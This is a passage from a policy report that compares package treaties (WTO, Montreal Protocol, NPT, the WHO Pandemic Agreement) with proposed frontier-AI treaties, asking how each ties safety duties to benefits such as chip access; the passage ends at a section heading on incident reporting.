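Steinberg traces the deadlock partly to the success of the 1994 agreement. Developing countries now had to open their own markets, so they demanded concessions on farm goods and other products in return, which well-organised industries in Europe and the United States opposed. Developing countries had also learned to link issues. In the previous round, a large economy could break up a single-issue coalition by offering one member a better deal. In Doha, the coalitions took common positions on many issues at once,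 so each member had more to lose by defecting.

Steinberg also blames the bilateral and regional trade agreements signed by the United States and the European Community. By 2009 the European Community had agreements with about 40 countries and the United States with 15. These agreements contained their own most-favoured-nation promises, so a partner would keep its access even if the two powers left the WTO and founded a replacement. He concludes that they could not repeat the power play.

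This last explanation is incomplete. Brazil, India and China, among the most important opponents of American and European demands, had no such agreement with either power in 2009. The two powers could still legally have threatened them. But the American and European governments knew these markets had grown so much that closing trade with them would also hurt American and European companies.

Both explanations apply to chips. A supplier that promises access in bilateral deals before a package treaty exists gives up the chance to withhold it later. Its threat to withhold chips also weakens as the buyer becomes an important customer or learns to make its own. A package based on chips may therefore be possible only for a limited time.

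Governments turned to smaller agreements instead. In 1996, 14 WTO members declared they would remove tariffs on information technology products, including semiconductors, and Patel counted 28 parties by 2003. They gave the lower tariffs to every WTO member, including those that had promised nothing. To limit free-riding, they agreed that the deal would take effect only once participants accounted for about 90 per cent of trade in these products, which left the countries outside with too small a share to matter much.

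Something similar might work for deployment limits, since a few countries build nearly all frontier models. If those countries agreed, they would not need to punish anyone else. But both the United States and China would have to take part, and they would still need a reason to accept the limits.

The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement of 2013, which simplifies customs procedures, ties duties to benefits more directly. Each developing country decides which provisions it will apply immediately, which after a delay, and which only after receiving technical help. Under an AI treaty, a poorer government could similarly accept a duty to investigate incidents, starting once other parties had trained its staff.

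### Ozone: a trade ban, a delay and a fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and as solvents. The original treaty required its parties to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and they later agreed to phase them out.

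Article 4 restricts trade with non-parties. From 1990 parties could not import the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to them. Parties also agreed to stop importing non-parties' products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party without CFC plants therefore lost its foreign suppliers, and one with plants lost many of its customers.

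The ban exempts a non-party if the parties confirm that it meets the same limits and reports its data, so a state can keep trading without ratifying. A similar exception in an AI treaty could help accommodate the United States, whose government sometimes observes treaties that its Senate has not approved.

The Protocol could enter into force only after it was ratified by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. This rule guaranteed that the main users would take part from the start, whereas the law of the sea convention required only a set number of ratifications.

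Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to complete each step. This did not satisfy China and India, which expected their people to buy many more refrigerators and could make CFCs at home. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Developed and developing countries have the same number of seats on its executive committee.

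The amended treaty acknowledges that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on this money and on access to technology. If one of them reports that it can't comply because the help has been inadequate, the parties cannot start a non-compliance procedure against it until they have considered its case. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had joined, making it the first UN treaty with universal membership. The parties have eliminated about 99 per cent of the controlled substances.

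### How much the trade ban explains

South Korea offers some of the best evidence that the ban mattered. It exported refrigerators, cars and electronics to countries in the Protocol, and joined in 1992 without drawing on the Fund. Scott Barrett considers the trade restrictions essential because they removed the advantage of staying outside and stopped factories from moving to countries without limits. Parties rarely had to use the ban, since nearly every state joined. An effective threat would be expected to produce this result, but there is little direct evidence of how much difference the threat made.

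The ban cannot explain why the United States wanted the treaty. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion. These figures cover a very long period and depend on how economists value a life, but even one-fiftieth of the benefits would exceed the cost.

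Producers were also unusually easy to persuade. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont of the United States, earned only a few per cent of its revenue from them. DuPont publicly backed international limits in 1986. Substitutes were not yet ready for every use, but DuPont and its main competitors had the laboratories to develop them and could expect to sell them at higher prices than CFCs. Some electronics companies saved money by finding ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs.

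The ban did not bring in China and India either, which stayed out until the Fund existed. It probably had most influence on smaller exporting countries, which could not ignore the large markets or bargain for much money. The countries that produced the most CFCs had their own reasons to act, so the parties needed the ban only to bring in the rest. Frontier AI may be the reverse, because the leading countries would bear most of the burden of the safety duties. A laboratory that has to delay its best model also has only its older models to sell as substitutes in the meantime.

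Governments report their own production and trade under the Montreal Protocol, and no international inspectors routinely visit factories. But CFCs escape into the air, where scientists can measure them. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since 2012, and a year later others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal production, and emissions fell. A concealed AI model leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, so an AI treaty could rely less on self-reporting.

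### Nuclear weapons: technology in return for renunciation

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 imposes different duties on two groups of states. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties renounce nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect them to verify that they do not divert nuclear material into bombs. In return they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the parties promise to exchange it as fully as possible.

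At first, countries outside the treaty could obtain much of this technology too. The treaty allowed sales to them as long as inspectors covered the supplied material and equipment, even if the buyer's other facilities remained closed to inspectors. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied before the treaty existed. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but they did not agree to require inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities until 1992. For more than twenty years, then, there was no firm rule against supplying outsiders, and the group that adopted one was informal and could make exceptions.

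In 2008, the group's 45 members agreed by consensus to exempt India from the 1992 rule, although India had never joined the treaty and had tested weapons again in 1998. The United States had urged the exemption because it wanted closer relations with India. India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspection, keep to its moratorium on tests and tighten its export controls, but it kept its weapons and could continue to make more.

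Supporters of the waiver argued that it let inspectors into reactors they had never been able to visit, and that India had not spread weapons technology to others. Opponents pointed out that other states had given up nuclear weapons to get the same trade, which India now received while keeping its own. Both claims are true. The waiver improved inspection, but it set a damaging precedent for a package treaty because India showed that an outsider could wait until it was too important to exclude. India later bought uranium from several countries, while Pakistan, also outside the treaty, asked for a similar exemption and did not get one.

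The waiver also shows how a supplier's other interests can undermine a club. The United States wanted a strategic partner in Asia, so it gave up part of the rule it had promoted. A government that licensed advanced chips under an AI treaty would feel similar pressure whenever an important ally refused to admit evaluators. The treaty could guard against this by requiring all members to consent to any exemption, but India's waiver also required consensus, and it passed after several reluctant states gave way.

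North Korea accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain and later left. It joined in 1985, but inspections that began in 1992 indicated that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended it during talks with the United States, left in 2003, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. It kept the knowledge and facilities it had acquired as a member, and the UN Security Council and individual governments later imposed penalties. Trained experts and downloaded model weights would be as difficult to take back from a state that left an AI treaty, but a supplier can stop providing new chips or close an online service at any time.

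Inspections can also miss violations by states that remain in the treaty. Iraq was a party when it secretly worked on a nuclear weapon in the 1980s, and inspectors missed the programme because they mainly checked the material Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency developed a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but states can decline it. An evaluator who sees only the models a developer presents could likewise miss the ones it doesn't.

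The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Access to technology cannot be the main reason so many countries joined, because only about thirty operate nuclear power plants. Many governments had no realistic way to build a bomb and gained security if their neighbours could not build one either, while others relied on American protection.

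### One side's duties go uninspected

States without nuclear weapons have long complained that the inspections apply mainly to them. The five recognised nuclear powers voluntarily let the agency visit some civilian sites, but no inspector checks whether they are negotiating in good faith, and the disarmament article sets no deadline. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of the warheads they had in the 1980s under separate agreements, the last of which, New START, expired in February 2026. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports an estimate of 12,241 warheads worldwide in January 2025, 90 per cent of them American or Russian.

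Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review how well they have carried it out. Their 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not submit the eight-page final draft for adoption because he saw no consensus. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that he said a very important reason was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons.

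Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on keeping criticism of Iran in the draft. Iran refused to accept it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international inspection. AP reported that Iran had meanwhile kept inspectors out of sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. Many other states wanted the conference to express concern about the agency's finding that Iran had violated its inspection agreement.

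Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that all three failures came from deadlock over a single regional issue, and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. But the problem in 2026 was wider than Iran. Viet said that more than one part of the text had caused difficulty. Even the draft that failed asked little of the nuclear powers. According to Geo News, negotiators had already removed a call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on a successor to New START and any mention of North Korea's nuclear programme.

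The treaty remains in force, and no party gained a right to keep only part of it. But its members could not agree on a statement about compliance by either side. An AI treaty could create a similar division if evaluators examined smaller countries' models while leading countries made only general promises about restraint or shared access. To avoid this, drafters could set deadlines and quantities for the promised benefits, so that the outside body checking the safety duties could check the benefits too.

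### Pandemics: pathogens and vaccines on an equal footing

Negotiators of the World Health Organization's (WHO) Pandemic Agreement tried to balance duties and benefits in the text. A country where a dangerous virus appears can help others by sharing samples and the virus's genetic sequence, which companies need to develop tests, vaccines and treatments, but richer countries may then buy most of these products. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples around the beginning of 2007 for this reason, after learning that a foreign company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia feared it could not afford. In 2011, WHO members agreed on a system for pandemic influenza under which companies that receive samples sign contracts promising vaccines or other help.

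Reporting a problem openly can also hurt the country that reports it. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. A government required to report an AI incident might likewise expect other countries to restrict its companies' products. A treaty could reduce this fear by promising technical help to states that report promptly and by limiting how other parties may respond.

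The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Article 12 provides for the rapid sharing of pathogens and the fair sharing of benefits "on an equal footing". Developing countries wanted that phrase because it prevents pathogen sharing from becoming a firm duty while benefit sharing is left to goodwill. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its production of relevant products, such as vaccines, for distribution. It would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices.

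The Assembly left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from a Canadian outlet hostile to WHO, reports that the Agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, and that negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. Once open for signature, the Agreement will need 60 ratifications to enter into force.

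Negotiators have not finished the annex after nine rounds of talks. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that delegates claimed significant progress on both access and benefits in the latest round, which ended on 13 November 2026. They will meet again in January, February and March, and the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Because the annex is unfinished, the Agreement still has no signatories and binds no one in December 2026, more than eighteen months after its adoption.

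The remaining disputes include which pathogens the system covers, what a state must do when it detects one, and which laboratories and databases may take part. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network after the September round, Ramakrishnan (2026) reported that positions were moving closer but delegates had not reached consensus. Some delegations saw no reason to rush because so much depended on the details.

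The dispute about databases resembles the problem of public model weights. If anyone can download a sequence anonymously, a company can develop a vaccine from it without joining the system or promising doses. Requiring users to register makes benefit-sharing easier to enforce, but it may slow down scientists during an outbreak. AI incident reports would raise a similar choice. Letting every developer read them would protect more people, but then no state would need to join the treaty to see them.

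Countries that stay outside the treaty are a further difficulty. The United States considers its withdrawal from WHO to have taken effect on 22 January 2026, and many important vaccine manufacturers are American. These companies could still sign contracts with WHO if the annex allows it, since the promised doses would come from them. But their government would have no treaty duty to encourage them to sign or to let the doses leave the country in an emergency. An AI treaty that relied on contracts with developers would have the same weakness if the government that licenses chip and model exports did not join.

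Waiting for the annex protects the exchange of duties for benefits. If the Agreement had opened for signature without it, developing countries might have accepted duties to share while the promised vaccines were still under negotiation. But waiting also delays the parts of the Agreement that governments no longer dispute. For AI, a disagreement about chips could postpone an agreed incident-reporting system for years. Negotiators could let reporting begin provisionally and end automatically if the rest of the package were not ready by a fixed date.

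### The four packages compared

Near-universal membership is weak evidence that a treaty's benefits led countries to accept its duties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has almost as many parties as the Montreal Protocol, even though countries outside it could still buy reactors for decades. The Uruguay Round trade package is better evidence, because many governments had refused similar obligations in the Tokyo Round and accepted them only after the United States and the European Community removed the option of staying under the old GATT terms.

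| Package | Benefit that members can deny | Treatment of outsiders | Inspection of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO agreements | Guaranteed access to members' markets | Lost the old GATT's guarantees after 1995, unless another trade agreement protected them | No inspectors; members notify their measures and bring disputes |
| Montreal Protocol | Trade in controlled chemicals and products containing them; money from the Fund for developing countries | Trade ban, except for non-parties that meet the limits and report data | Governments report their own data; measurements of the air can reveal large violations |
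| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear materials and technology | Could buy under limited inspections until 1992; India has had an exemption since 2008 | International inspectors check states without nuclear weapons; nobody inspects progress on disarmament |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement, not yet in force | A reserved share of vaccines, tests and treatments | Unsettled while the annex is unfinished | Unsettled; contracts would bind participating manufacturers |

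## What treaties have been proposed for frontier AI, and how tightly do they tie duties to benefits?

Researchers and campaigners have written most of the AI treaties proposed so far, and no government has adopted any of their texts. The Council of Europe's convention, the first binding AI treaty that governments negotiated, offers its members no reward for accepting its duties. The proposals range from a treaty that would let only its members own large clusters of AI chips to a convention that would leave most obligations for later. Four questions help to compare them:

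- May a party exclude a duty and still belong?
- Does the treaty reserve any benefits for its parties?
- What happens to states that stay outside?
- Must a party that leaves give up the whole treaty?

### A treaty that lets only its members hold AI chips

The strictest proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, argue that building superintelligence with present methods would lead to human extinction. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It is illustrative, and its drafters acknowledge that they are not well versed in international law.

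Under one proposed treaty, parties would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at twenty times that amount, so the treaty would stop frontier development rather than regulate it. Developers could still do smaller runs, but would need approval from a new International Superintelligence Agency for those above 10²² operations. Parties would also have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that the agency monitors.

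Article I ties these duties to a benefit. Only parties to the treaty may carry out AI work that is acceptable under international supervision, and only they may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Under Article VI, AI chip sales between parties have "a presumption of approval", while sales to non-parties have "a presumption of denial".

However, members mostly gain permission. The draft gives no party a right to buy chips from another, and a party needs the owner's consent to access models it did not train. A country with few chips would accept the inspections in return for only the chance to find a willing seller.

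The MIRI Technical Governance Team has proposed a closely related agreement with more generous terms. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses of AI, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. Members would also ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement, so that companies there couldn't undercut members' companies by spending less on safety and monitoring.

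The team expects the United States and China to be among the founders. It argues that a coalition of these two and their close allies would control virtually all production of advanced AI hardware, because Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the processors and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. It acknowledges that members would have to pay to monitor each outsider. Those costs are highest at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members, and may deter small countries from joining early.

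The If Anyone Builds It draft has no article on reservations, so the default rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply. To help resist a reservation against inspections, other parties could cite Article I, which obliges each party to carry out all the treaty's other obligations, and the preamble, which recognises that the treaty's stability depends on verifying every party's compliance. An explicit ban on such reservations would be safer than relying on these passages.

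### Force against outsiders

States outside the treaty would lose chips and could also be attacked. Article XII allows a party to take "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to develop superintelligence. Parties should normally try sanctions and other peaceful measures first, but they could then sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence. A non-member that trained a model the size of GPT-4 for ordinary commercial reasons could therefore become a target.

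This article is the legally weakest part of the design. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it, and the UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The draft relies on self-defence, including pre-emptive action, but many governments reject a right to strike before an attack is imminent.

If a court found that Article XII authorised aggression, the whole treaty could be void, including its limits on training and its chip rules. Lawyers generally count the ban on aggression among the peremptory norms, and a treaty that conflicts with such a norm when states conclude it is void as a whole. A package that relied on trade penalties alone would not run this risk.

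A party could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula taken from nuclear treaties. It would have to leave the whole treaty and, during the notice period, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it would still be exposed to protective actions. North Korea, by contrast, kept the nuclear facilities it had acquired as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

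Despite this strictness, If Anyone Builds It expects in its introduction that different treaties would in practice cover different parts of the draft, as with nuclear weapons, where separate agreements created the inspection agency, banned proliferation and limited arsenals. If governments divided the draft this way, a state might join the chip agreement but refuse the limits on research, unless each treaty required membership of the others.

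### Chips and trade for states with certified safety rules

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes linking two instruments so that access to advanced chips depends on meeting safety standards. An International AI Agency would set the standards for frontier AI and check whether countries met them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. A country that failed the check could regain access by meeting the standards. The proposal follows Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes nuclear exports depend on safeguards.

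A government could refuse the agency's standards without violating the chip agreement, but it could not then import the chips. The condition on exports serves the same purpose as a ban on reservations in a single treaty.

Belfield gives two reasons why the threat to withhold chips would be effective. First, companies need each new generation of chips to compete at the frontier, so a country cannot stockpile enough before it breaks the rules. Second, many steps in AI chip production have only one to three suppliers, whereas each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The chip companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of governments could start the agreement.

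He also acknowledges that countries without strong AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent a system that divides states into those that may hold advanced chips and those that may not. China might see the system as hostile. He responds that American export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, and that his agreement would at least offer it a way back. Still, he thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely.

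That answer is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2024. China may now buy Nvidia's H200 under licence without admitting any evaluators. For this chip, the agreement would add a condition to a sale that is already possible, and a buyer is less likely to welcome that than the end of a ban. The order of Belfield's steps is another problem. He would start with a register of chips, then add custody controls and hardware security features. States would withhold chips from countries outside the agency only in the last phase, so until then suppliers could sign ordinary trade deals that promise chips without safety duties.

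The agreement also does little to bind the United States, which does not need to import chips from its own companies. For the United States, Belfield relies on a shared fear of risk and on regulated countries' interest in preventing a "compute haven" where developers could escape the rules. The second motive applies only if the United States has already chosen to regulate its developers strictly.

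In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed tying safety standards to trade in AI products. As *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the proposal, an International AI Organisation would certify that a country enforces international standards. To be certified, the country would also have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

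This rule addresses a weakness of export bans: every supplier would rather have another supplier give up its sales. If Japan and France were both certified and Japan kept buying AI services from an uncertified country, Japan would lose its certification and therefore its unrestricted trade with France. Each member therefore has a reason to help exclude outsiders, even when doing so costs it money.

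The rule burdens certified countries more if the country outside the club makes the best models. If the United States refused certification, certified countries would have to restrict American AI products or give up their place in the club. Trager and colleagues also accept that the arrangement might work through international standards without a treaty. It would then have no formal reservations or withdrawal, but a country that stopped enforcing the standards would lose its certification.

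Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, published by Lawfare in 2024, sketches a policy for the United States and its allies rather than a treaty text. These countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems with other countries, and use their control over chips to keep non-members from undermining these efforts. The promise to share would strengthen safety duties only if countries had to regulate their own developers to receive the benefits. Otherwise, it would give them no reason to start.

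### A treaty with strict duties and no reward

Scholefield and colleagues propose what they call a conditional AI safety treaty, under which a company may continue developing a model only while public evaluators judge the model's risk acceptable. The treaty would not make any benefit conditional on a state's performance of its duties.

The proposed treaty would apply to civilian and military models trained with more than a threshold amount of computation. Public AI safety institutes would test these models at intervals during development, with at least some access to their inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private auditors could check the company's security and management, and cloud providers would report how much computation their customers used. Incident reporting comes earlier in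 the plan because people may support a treaty only after they have seen concrete harm.

These duties are demanding, but the list of provisions has no clause on reservations, non-parties or withdrawal, and it reserves no benefits for parties. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising incentives, but they made neither a term of the treaty. They also argue that the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. As proposed, both governments would have to accept outside control over their leading companies for safety alone, and each would be tempted to wait for the other to do so first.

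### A framework convention with protocols

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, compare separate single-issue treaties with a framework convention followed by protocols, the model that Singapore's foreign minister raised in September. They favour a modified form of the framework.

Framework conventions normally create duties that each state must fulfil regardless of what the others do. A package treaty is interdependent by design, meaning that one party's performance depends on that of the others. A framework convention becomes interdependent only if its drafters add conditions.

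The main attraction of a framework convention is that many states could join it. Villalobos and Maas fear that without a common framework, the United States and its allies may conclude a treaty on model safety with duties mild enough to preserve their lead. China might then lead a rival treaty among developing countries, emphasising benefit-sharing and stricter measures against risk. A framework convention could keep both groups in one system by letting them accept general promises on safety and benefits before anyone settled the details. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues had a similar aim when they proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges in 2024, with nine possible protocols.

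The detailed rules that follow a framework convention may take a long time to agree. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The Cartagena and Nagoya protocols entered into force 10 and 21 years after the Convention on Biological Diversity. Legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whom Villalobos and Maas cite, argues that states choose a framework because they are already deadlocked, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too.

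States can also ratify different protocols, which undermines the unity of the system. They can leave part of the system just as easily. Canada, for example, withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2012 but remained in the climate convention.

Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid that combines firm obligations with protocols negotiated later. The convention would contain firm obligations wherever states already agree, perhaps including a ban on certain dangerous systems, and an institution would verify compliance from the start. The convention would also list the protocols that states must negotiate and set deadlines for them. It could make access to members' markets depend on meeting risk-management standards, and make certain AI benefits depend on fulfilling the treaty.

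With those conditions, a framework convention could tie the duties in its main text to benefits almost as tightly as a package would. The list of protocols is weaker, because a state can keep a promise to negotiate a protocol on evaluation access by attending every session and then decline to ratify the result.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024. The convention aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe may also join (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

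It looks hard for a state to accept only part of the convention. The convention permits only one reservation, which lets a federal state adapt its obligations to the division of powers between its central government and its regions. A party that withdraws must leave the whole convention.

The convention builds flexibility into the duties themselves. Parties must apply its principles and obligations to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must address the risks in keeping with the convention's purpose, but it may do so by applying the same obligations or by taking other suitable measures. It states its choice in a declaration, which it can later change. Because the convention itself offers this choice, the declaration is not a reservation, and other parties cannot object to it as one.

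Companies build nearly all frontier models, so this choice covers most of what an AI safety treaty would need to regulate. One party could pass a binding law while another relied on softer measures, and both could claim to comply. Villalobos and Maas also criticise the convention's exceptions for national security, national defence and activities before deployment. The pre-deployment exception particularly affects evaluators, who are supposed to find dangerous capabilities before a model is released.

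The convention reserves no benefits for its parties and takes no measures against non-parties. A country that took no part in the negotiations can join only with the unanimous consent of the parties. Eleven non-member states took part, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Five were Latin American and the others were high-income countries. Neither China nor any African country was among them.

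Governments signed the convention quickly but have been slow to ratify it. The European Union, the United States and Britain were among the first signatories in September 2024, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. Armenia signed in January 2026 and Albania in June 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

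The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union is not a member state, so its ratification counts only toward the total of five. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, reports that the EU's ratification was still the only one in September. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. Even if four more ratifications had arrived before the end of September, it could not have entered into force before January 2027, so it is not yet in force in December 2026.

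Portfolio offers several explanations for the delay, drawing on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. Ratification may require a vote in parliament, legal review and new domestic laws. It would also create a conference of the parties that could interpret the convention and monitor how governments apply it. A government that only signs can already present itself as a supporter of the first binding AI treaty, and it gains little more by ratifying. A package treaty would give governments more reason to ratify if it gave chips or market access only to states that had done so.

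### The proposals compared

The table lists answers to the four questions for the main texts. Where an entry is "no clause", the default rules of treaty law would apply.

| Proposal | May a party exclude a duty? | Benefits for parties only | Treatment of outsiders | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It draft | No clause | Permission to hold large chip clusters and do supervised AI work | Chip sales presumed denied; force possible if they pursue superintelligence | Whole treaty, after giving up large clusters |
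| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Only by giving up chip imports | Large quantities of the most advanced chips | No such chips until they meet the standards | A state that stops complying loses imports but can regain them |
| Certification proposed by Trager and colleagues | Only by losing certification | Unrestricted AI trade with certified countries | Certified countries restrict AI trade with them | A state that stops complying loses certification |
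| Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty | No clause | None | No clause | No clause |
| Villalobos and Maas' framework convention | Yes, if the duty is in a protocol | Market access and some AI benefits, if drafters include them | Could lose market access unless they meet its standards | Usually possible for one protocol alone |
| Council of Europe convention | One reservation, for federal states; each party chooses how to cover companies | None | No penalty | Whole convention |

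The designs that control exports or trade tie duties to benefits most tightly, and two of them do not need a single treaty. The Council of Europe convention has the strictest rule on reservations but does not tie its duties to any benefits.

### One package or separate agreements?

Supporters of a package fear that governments will sign only the easy parts. If a framework convention had separate protocols on chips and evaluators, a country could ratify the chip protocol and postpone the evaluator protocol indefinitely, much as the United States joined the UN climate convention but never ratified its Kyoto Protocol. On this view, negotiators who allow separate protocols give away the benefit that could have persuaded reluctant states to accept the safety duties.

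The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a group of mainly Chinese experts, recommends a single framework centred on the United Nations, on the grounds that AI governance is becoming fragmented. It also criticises export controls and technological blockades as a zero-sum approach. Supporters of that position might welcome a universal treaty but reject one that withheld chips from countries outside it.

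Those who favour separate agreements worry that, because AI develops quickly, a government that waits for a complete bargain may have no rules when a dangerous model appears. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, expect short-term progress to come from non-binding agreements and declarations among different groups of states, according to Scholefield and colleagues. These could prepare the way for later treaties.

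The historical record does not clearly show whether package treaties or framework conventions with protocols take effect faster. The law of the sea package took 21 years from the opening of the conference to its entry into force, about as long as the slowest of the protocols. Modest treaties can also be slow. The Council of Europe convention requires little of governments regarding private companies, yet it has waited more than two years for enough ratifications. The fastest case, the Montreal Protocol, combined both methods. It was a protocol to a framework convention, but its text included both limits on chemicals and a ban on trade with most countries that had not joined. It took effect only four months after its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer.

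The other fear is that the leading states will refuse a package. Schwab and colleagues report two recent arguments of this kind. Anton Leicht argues that international instruments cannot bind a US government that sees control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. Researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, argue that geopolitical rivalry rules out binding commitments and that meaningful coordination will be feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

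These arguments against a package apply almost as strongly to a separate treaty on evaluators or deployment limits, which would also need the United States and China but offer them less in return. Separate agreements have an advantage mainly where other states can cooperate usefully without either country. Schwab and colleagues think that governments without a frontier developer cannot on their own write treaties that constrain the leading laboratories, but can build the institutions those treaties would use.

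Even that work is at an early stage. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the European Union, and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the European Union imposed a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated. The governments most willing to start without the two leading powers would first have to create many of these duties in their own law.

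Negotiators could also link the protocols to each other. Most protocols are open only to parties to the framework convention, and a protocol on chips could be open only to states that had ratified the protocol on evaluation access. Governments could then begin with general principles and incident reporting, which states need little reward to accept, without giving any state chips before it ratified the evaluation protocol. A state that later withdrew from the evaluation protocol would also have to lose its place in the chip protocol.

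Linked protocols would keep duties tied to benefits but would cause some delay, because nobody would receive chips under the treaty until the evaluation rules were ready. Until then, the supplying states, including the United States, would have to avoid guaranteeing access to the same chips in other deals.

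## Could reporting, evaluation access and deployment limits be tied to benefits in practice?

A treaty that offers chips in return for safety duties can work only if other parties find out when a government breaks a duty, and someone can then cut off that government's chips while doing so still matters. Nobody has tried this for frontier AI, but existing domestic laws and the events of 2026 provide some evidence about each duty and benefit.

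### Incident reporting

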